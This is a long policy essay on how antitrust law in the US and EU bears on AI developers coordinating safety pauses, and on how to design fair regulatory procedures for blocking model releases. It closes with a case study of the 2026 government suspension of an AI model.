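Companies may lobby the government together, even for a law that would ruin their competitors. The Supreme Court established this petitioning immunity in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned against truckers. It confirmed the rule in 1965 in the dispute between the small coal company and the miners' union that Williamson analysed.

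Allied Tube claimed the same immunity because governments adopt the code. The Court refused because the association was not a legislature. The damages covered only the sales that the plastic company lost because buyers followed the code without being legally required to. The immunity also doesn't protect people who jointly refuse to work in order to get a new law. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The Court held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se. AI developers may therefore jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them down, but they can't safely agree to stop releasing models until Congress passes it.

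Encouragement from officials does not give companies immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court held that such approval would not have made them immune, because Congress had not authorised it. A president's support does not change the Sherman Act, so the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 should keep the case in mind when they meet to discuss safety standards.

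A state may replace competition with regulation, and those who carry out its policy are then immune from federal antitrust law. Private parties have this immunity only if the state has clearly stated the policy and actively supervises them.

The leading case on supervision is about tooth whitening. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists. When salons and mall kiosks began to offer whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers and their suppliers to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people working in the trade needs active supervision, even if the state created it. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, must actually review their substance, and must not compete in the same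 market.

Suppose California let a council of AI developers decide which models were safe to release. Under the dental board ruling, the members could be liable for blocking a rival unless an independent state official had examined the decision, rather than just signed a list of the council's decisions.

### European law

European law leaves more room for the safety argument. The EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development", which closely describes a pact to slow AI research. But another clause permits an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition.

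The Court of Justice has also accepted some public-interest aims outside that clause. *Wouters* (2002) concerned a Dutch bar rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court agreed that the rule restricted competition, but allowed it because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for lawyers' independence and professional secrecy. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspensions for doping. The Court reviewed the anti-doping rules under competition law and upheld them as a proportionate way to keep sport fair. In both cases, an American court that followed *Professional Engineers* would have had to look for a benefit to competition.

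The *Superleague* judgment of December 2023 limits this reasoning. Twelve football clubs had announced a new European league in 2021, and FIFA and UEFA, which run competitions themselves, threatened to ban the clubs and their players. The Court held that the *Wouters* reasoning does not apply to an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. Such an agreement needs convincing evidence that it meets the conditions of the treaty's own exception. An agreement on a joint release date would probably be treated this way. Developers could still rely on *Wouters* to defend a common safety test that weakens competition only as a side effect, though it's unclear whether a group of AI companies would count as the kind of association the Court had in mind.

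FIFA and UEFA had required anyone who wanted to start a competition to get their approval first. The Court said that a body that also competes in the market can lawfully require such approval only under criteria and procedures that are transparent, objective, precise, non-discriminatory and proportionate. If a group of developers wanted to certify other companies' models in Europe, it would have to write such criteria before it turned anyone down.

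Safety standards can also break the law by being too weak. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaning exhaust gases, they agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI safety standard should therefore be a minimum that any developer may exceed.

### The dispute over a waiver

The American argument had begun by June 2026, when Felstead discussed an essay in which the Anthropic Institute said the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In addition to the embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wrote that the government need not take part in their talks but would have to "issue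 a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

OpenAI disagreed about the waiver. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". By 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Both companies may be right, because talking about safety is usually legal already, but a shared limit on progress probably isn't.

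Critics responded within days:

- On 13 September Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest here, but it is also the kind of smaller rival that such rules could hurt.
- On 14 September Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exemption for AI.
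- On 15 September the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.
- On 19 September Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in a podcast that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He added that genuine safety work needs no exemption, because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

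Ferguson is right that combining regulation with an exemption is worse than either alone, because regulation can keep newcomers out and an exemption can stop the remaining companies from competing with each other. Kanter's point is weaker. A company can make its own model safe without talking to anybody, but it can't slow its rivals down alone, and Amodei's case for coordination depends on what rivals do.

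The Justice Department was more welcoming. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. The invitation was useful, but a meeting gives a company no protection in court.

On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations. On the same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

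### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of paying customers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September. Huamani (2026) reports in the Los Angeles Times that they don't mind if a company slows down on its own. The subscribers also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, about the competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

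The subscribers have to prove an agreement, because similar conduct alone isn't illegal. Altman said publicly that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier, and he matched Amodei's promise to let evaluators in. But neither statement is a promise to delay a release. The subscribers could point to Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run, but Anthropic can answer that it made that choice alone.

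The AI subscribers also have to show a loss. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a suit by consumers who said Google's deals with other companies had held back innovation in search. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they offered no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers would need something like an internal schedule showing a finished model and a later release date.

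The damages could be large. Suppose a jury decided that a six-month delay had reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5 percent. Each customer would have lost $6. For 10 million customers, that makes $60 million, or $180 million after tripling, and each company in the agreement could be liable for the whole amount.

The case is still at an early stage. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That ruling does not determine whether an agreement existed.

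On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of competition experts without naming them. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected even to weighing safety against competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and which the agencies aren't equipped to do. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber had asked them to choose between "no exemption is needed" and "an exemption or guidance is needed". Experts who wanted only guidance could have chosen either, so the written answers are more informative than a count of votes would be.

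### Agreements in order of legal risk

The ranking below is a judgement about American law, because no court has yet ruled on any of these kinds of AI safety agreement.

| Agreement | Risk | Main reason | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on software flaws and attacks | Low | The companies still compete on everything they sell | Leave out prices, customers and release plans, and admit smaller firms |
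| Common safety tests | Low to medium | Buyers can compare models, but large firms may write tests that suit them | Let independent experts choose the tests, and let each firm decide what to do with the result |
| A shared auditor whose findings pause several firms | Medium to high | One firm's failed test holds back another firm's product | The auditor warns everyone, and each firm decides alone |
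| A joint limit on capability | High | Rivals agree not to offer a better product | Agree on safeguards for a dangerous capability, with no upper limit |
| A joint release date or delay | Very high | It is a direct limit on output, and a court could condemn it per se | Each firm sets its own date |

Even at the low end, who may join matters. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and gives members access that others don't get. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an argument from April that this could violate the Sherman Act. The sharing itself is probably fine. A security company that had good safeguards and still couldn't join would have a stronger complaint.

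A shared test becomes a capability limit once the members promise not to release a model that fails it. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint at which models that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would need particular safety certificates before further development or release. This is less restrictive than a ban on all such models, because a company can meet the condition and go ahead. According to Clubic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar distinction between giving up on better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe.

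The auditor in the table comes from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Felstead analyses. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, the other developers are told and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting a safety threshold. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but so is the effect, because no company can rely on the others to pause. A formal agreement makes pauses more reliable through notices, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove that an agreement exists. Separate contracts with one auditor fall between independent decisions and a formal agreement.

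### The legal tools compared

The easiest tool to use is the 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. In it, the agencies say that companies sharing technical information about threats, such as an attack's signature, are unlikely to have an antitrust problem. Mondaq notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate on capabilities, output or release dates. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. That statute was due to expire in 2025 and has since depended on short extensions, so a company should check that it is still in force.

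A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The process can be fast. In 2020, during the pandemic, officials promised to answer urgent requests about medical supplies within a week. The letter suits plans for a joint laboratory or a common test well. It does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, though according to Mondaq, courts may find this kind of guidance persuasive.

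General guidance would help companies that don't want to submit every plan. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. According to AI Central, they opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, took comments until May and had issued nothing by the summer. In September, Woodward's department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That seems right for the first two rows of the table.

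The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss, which in the subscription example would be $60 million instead of $180 million. But it generally doesn't protect a promise to refrain from other research. Developers could use it to work together on studying how to control AI agents, but not to agree that each will train fewer of them.

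A statutory exemption could cover a real slowdown and would bind private plaintiffs too. But companies might use it for ordinary collusion, and Congress may be slow to correct a mistake. The Defense Production Act offers an American model with safeguards. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence in antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and federal officials attend the meetings and keep records. An AI exemption without at least those conditions would be hard to justify.

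Direct regulation avoids most of these problems. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at a certain capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. The statute would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as calling regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing" in September, and in November he turned to proposals for legislation. He argues for voluntary coordination because laws take time. That reason supports a temporary arrangement under government supervision, but not a permanent exemption.

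A court could also order a pause. On 12 November four non-profits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A settlement in which all five companies accepted the same pause would still be an agreement among competitors, unlike an order that a judge imposed against their wishes.

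## Design a procedure that can be trusted

If a law requires developers to stop at a certain capability, somebody still has to decide whether a particular model has reached it, and that person will sometimes be wrong. A good procedure makes it easier to correct honest mistakes and detect favouritism.

### What each safeguard prevents

A hypothetical company with 80 employees has built a model for finding software flaws. A federal agency can block the model's release, and a much larger company already sells a similar one.

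The agency should publish its criteria before the small company applies, because officials who write them after seeing a model can choose ones it will fail. *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026) relays reports that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for the voluntary reviews. Instead, it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in person. A company outside that meeting would have to learn the criteria from its competitors. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. The agency can keep the questions secret and still publish which abilities it tests, how long the testers get and what result counts as a failure.

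The people who test a model shouldn't also decide whether it can be deployed, because a team that does both can adjust its findings to suit the decision it wants. If the testers report that the model completed 22 of 32 steps in an attack and another official decides whether that is too many, everybody can compare the finding with the decision.

The official should then give written reasons that name the harm, the test result and the milder measures that would not have worked. Anyone can later compare two decisions and ask why the large company's model passed and the small company's failed. A deadline prevents the agency from blocking a model by delaying its decision until the company runs out of money.

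An appeal lets someone other than the regulator correct a mistaken restriction, but it has to be fast. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can revoke an airline's certificate with immediate effect. The airline can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board has five days to rule on that question and 60 days to decide the whole appeal. An AI appeal could follow the same timetable while the model stays off the market.

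An evaluator who owns shares in the larger company should recuse themselves. Disclosure alone doesn't remove a bias, but it helps others judge how far to trust the result. The rule should cover donors, recent employers, spouses and job negotiations, because the dispute over METR concerned ties like these.

Before American bank regulators approve most bank mergers, they must ask the attorney general for a report on competition, due within 30 days, or 10 in an emergency. An AI agency could likewise ask the competition authority for a report before it adopts a rule or refuses a model. The agency would have to answer the authority's objections in its written reasons, but the authority wouldn't need a veto.

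An expiry date stops a restriction from staying in force just because nobody has a reason to reopen it. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, can issue an emergency rule without the usual consultation, but must replace it with an ordinary one within six months.

Helping small companies pay for testing keeps a sound test from becoming a barrier to entry. The FDA charged about $4.3 million to review a full new-drug application in fiscal 2025, but it waives the fee for a small company's first application. The company must still pay for its clinical trials, which cost far more. An AI agency could go further and give developers below a revenue limit the same standard tests as everyone else, free of charge.

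### How American courts review the reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had dropped a rule that required either airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to fit belts that passengers could detach. The Court sent the decision back because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

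Under *State Farm*, an agency has to look at the relevant data and explain how the facts lead to its decision. It normally loses if it did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reached a result too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise

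This is much stricter than the rational basis test, because the judge considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time. The stated reason also has to be the real one. In 2019 the Court rejected the Commerce Department's claim that it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Records showed that the department had wanted the question before it looked for a reason.

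Suppose an agency blocks a model that completed 22 steps of the simulated attack but allows the sale of a rival model that completed 23. If the developer sued, the agency would probably lose unless it could justify the different treatment, for instance by showing that the rival has better safeguards. But winning may not help the developer much. Judges defer to agencies on technical predictions, and they often send a decision back for a better explanation, so the agency can refuse the model again a few months later.

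Claims of national security weaken this check. Agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and take comments, but not when the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but the company can't rebut evidence it has never seen. Congress can also remove the review, as it did when it exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. Courts may therefore never apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to an export control order such as the one against Fable 5. An informal request can escape review too, because courts generally review only final decisions, and a phone call asking a company to limit its customers may not count as one.

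Companies keep some protection even when the government cites national security. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Where the ordinary test applies, a security claim can fail it. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. Part of the Pentagon's evidence was an award to Xiaomi's founder that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received.

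Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism that they reveal very little about how they test frontier models. Agencies would do better to publish a version of their reasons for a restriction and let a lawyer with security clearance argue the company's side on the secret part. British courts use such lawyers in national security cases, though the lawyers usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the people they represent.

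### The schemes compared

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in law. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can tell the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider is entitled to be told the exact grounds, to have a hearing (unless the matter is too urgent) and to have the decision reviewed by the EU's courts. Members of the scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a risk must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests. But the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an investigation and no expiry date for a restriction.

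California's SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, if they use any. Even under Illinois's yearly audit, an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework can miss that the framework is weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another that it treats as the real one.

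Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, annotated OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not refuse a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that CAISI's role would be closer to that of a well-funded government testing team than to a gate on releases. She finds the combination of disclosure and later liability workable for most risks, though a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

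In his June essay, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model, but only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's accompanying framework adds fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and officials would review the criteria for who must comply at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

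On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation, which go further:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models. Officials could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure.
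- Every frontier company would admit independent evaluators with almost the same access as employees.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that cross one without matching safety and security.

The last power would extend to models that pose no imminent risk, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article that lists the principles in detail. On that list, the tests also cover "other national-security risks", which is much vaguer than the four categories in June. A government that wanted to punish a company could probably find a risk that fits that phrase.

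Amodei and OpenAI also disagree about state laws. Amodei's federal law would set a minimum, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws on the same risks. Khan objects to the timing. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI's tests for some of those risks don't exist yet, so there could be a period with neither the laws nor the tests. The timing also matters because the states may act faster than Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

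OpenAI's latest proposal came out within hours of Amodei's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and for developers to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It favours perplexity, alongside other tests, as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

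$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

This criterion would have the advantage of being fixed and published, but it isn't ready for use in a law. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its own scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal doesn't name anyone to enforce the limits. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, called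 for common measurements and incident reporting, which would have to be in place before a law could use the criterion.

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators. Under their proposal, the government sets the required result, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. Private regulators compete to supervise developers, and each developer has to hire one. The government inspects the regulators and can revoke their licences. Amodei's June essay includes this as an alternative to a government tester.

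| Scheme | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Deadline for a decision | Reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can test too | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | None | Written grounds, a hearing unless urgent, EU courts |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | No decision to make | No refusal to appeal |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | Nobody | No decision to make | No refusal to appeal |
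| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI, and assessors it certifies | Nobody | Set by law; the model can go ahead if CAISI is late | The developer publishes the findings and its response |
| Amodei's June framework | A government or authorised private evaluator | The government, for four kinds of risk | Not specified | Protection against favouritism, in general terms |
| Amodei's five principles | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | An agency, which can also stop training and internal use | Not specified | A defined procedure, with details still to write |
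| OpenAI's November proposal | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Licensed private regulators | The private regulator | The private regulator, if its licence includes that power | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence |

The AI Act does not require the Commission to consult a competition authority before it restricts a model, and neither company proposes such a requirement. Small developers also get little help. OpenAI promises in its blueprint to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but Khan points out that the blueprint does not specify the threshold or who pays for compliance. It offers grants to organisations that assess models, but not to the small companies whose models must pass the assessments.

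### Rules, speed and expertise

Fixed rules treat companies alike and let them plan, but they go out of date, and developers can learn to comply without reducing the risk. Discretion lets officials respond to unforeseen dangers but also gives every company a reason to lobby them. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, the basic 60 to 90 days would apply to everyone, but a company would gain if the agency made its rival wait another 90. Congress could limit the agency to one extension of fixed length and require new evidence for it.

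Even an outright ban needs some discretion. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. To enforce it, somebody would have to decide which models are superintelligent.

A sensible procedure fixes the timetable and testing conditions in advance and leaves officials to judge the results. When they want to change a binding standard, they should publish a draft, take comments and apply the new version only to later applicants. Khan adds that open consultation helps prevent capture, since a body that can quietly rewrite its own standards will hear mostly from the most technically capable companies.

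A dangerous model may cause harm while the agency is still hearing objections. Emergency orders partly solve this problem by letting the agency act at once and hear the company within days. It is harder to decide what should happen when the agency misses a deadline. OpenAI would allow the model's release, while Khan suggests a limited extension.

The earlier example of testing before release helps to compare them. There, release cost an expected $1 billion, against $0.2 billion for each month of testing plus $0.25 billion for a possible block. If the test needs $m$ more months, waiting is cheaper when

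$$0.2m + 0.25 < 1$$

which allows up to three whole months. So a one-month extension would easily be worth it and an open-ended one would not. The agency also needs enough testers to meet its deadlines honestly. Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems than others. FDA staff disputed the data, but the worry that officials rush to finish on time is reasonable. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects expert salaries to be a bigger problem than computing costs.

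Those experts mostly work for the companies that CAISI would test. Barring all of them would leave the agency unable to judge the evidence. Khan accepts that hiring from these companies is almost unavoidable, and recommends recusal and a cooling-off period before an official can take an industry job. She thinks the method of measurement may matter more than the law, because whoever writes the test for a dangerous ability decides in practice what counts as dangerous. Developers should be able to comment on a draft test. A public body should write the final version, and a laboratory with no stake in it should check that it works.

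### Capture of agencies and of private evaluators

The case against central approval is that companies and politicians need to influence only one body. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He says that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for the officials who could switch it off, and that companies with many lawyers would write the rules. His start-up gives him an interest in the matter, but the Civil Aeronautics Board is a good precedent for his fear.

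The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model, is another. It lets manufacturers' own employees carry out much of its certification work. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it made an automatic flight control system more powerful without properly informing key FAA officials. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the employees who do this work. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing for information about it.

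A more direct problem with private evaluators is that their customers can leave. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings. Licensed AI regulators that compete for developers' business could face the same pressure.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues published an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show which change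 mattered most. It is still the best evidence here that an audit's result depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on tests run by the company or by testers it selected, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Under the White House accord, the six companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the White House statement. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) wants rules for auditors too, partly so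 that careless audit firms can't undercut careful ones. He is probably right, though he would benefit from such rules.

Hot Air objects that the few people able to evaluate frontier models come from the same movement as Anthropic, so independent audits would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. It exaggerates in claiming that Anthropic and its circle control all of these evaluators, but the small pool is a fair concern, and it applies equally to a government agency that hires from it. Embedded evaluators also depend on the company for access. According to thezvi, they haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

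The United States has only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the main tests itself, as Khan suggests. A public agency should make the decision, because courts can review that decision and voters can hold someone responsible for it. The agency should pick a second laboratory by lot to repeat some of the tests, and pay it from a levy on all large developers. A company or a president who wanted a particular answer would then have to influence two separate groups.

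### Review after adoption

Before the restriction starts, the agency should write down what it expects, including its estimate of each term in the break-even inequality. It should also measure, as a baseline, how well the restricted model and the best open-weight model do at the dangerous task, how often skilled testers get past the safeguards, and how many incidents occur. It should start collecting the competition figures from the earlier table at the same time. Before it counts incidents, it has to settle what an incident is. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable one.

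After one year, reviewers can judge the procedure. They should compare waiting times for large and small companies whose models raised similar risks, count how many decisions changed on appeal, and have a second laboratory retest some of the models without knowing the first result. They should also repeat the dangerous task with the latest open-weight models and test a random sample of exempt models, since an agency that examines only large models will never find a dangerous small one.

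The small number of models tested will limit what the agency can conclude. If it tests 30 models and finds none dangerous, the true share of dangerous models could be almost 10 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence). The upper limit is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ tests that find no dangerous model, so the agency would need about 300 such tests to bring the limit down to 1 percent.

After two years, reviewers can repeat the break-even calculation with actual costs. They should compare prices and the entry of new developers with those for AI products the rule doesn't cover, and measure how much later models reached customers than in countries without the rule. They can't learn much from the absence of a catastrophe. If the restriction cut the yearly risk of an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of two years without one rose only from 96 to 98 percent. Tests of safeguards and reports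 of near misses are more informative.

| Result | What should follow |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model does the dangerous task equally well | End the restriction on the closed model, unless it still prevents a measurable share of misuse |
| Software companies have repaired the flaws that justified a delay | End the delay |
| The second laboratory often contradicts the first | Stop blocking models on that test alone until somebody fixes it |
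| Milder safeguards now stop nearly as much misuse | Replace the ban with those safeguards |
| Small developers wait longer for models of similar risk | Keep the standard, and pay for more testers or help with costs |
| Costs exceed the highest plausible benefit | Repeal the rule |

The review could also support a stricter rule, for example if the random sample included dangerous models that the threshold had missed. The agency shouldn't review its own rule, so Congress could assign the review to GAO. An order against a single model should lapse after perhaps 90 days and a general rule after two and a half years, unless officials renew it with new reasons. The longer period leaves six months to act on the two-year review.

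## Applying the tests to the American interventions of summer 2026

The US government had no such procedure to follow in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by order and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by request.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, who use it for cyber defence. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

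Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learnt of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that, according to a later court complaint, the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

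On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. 9to5Mac reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the licence requirement after the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity.

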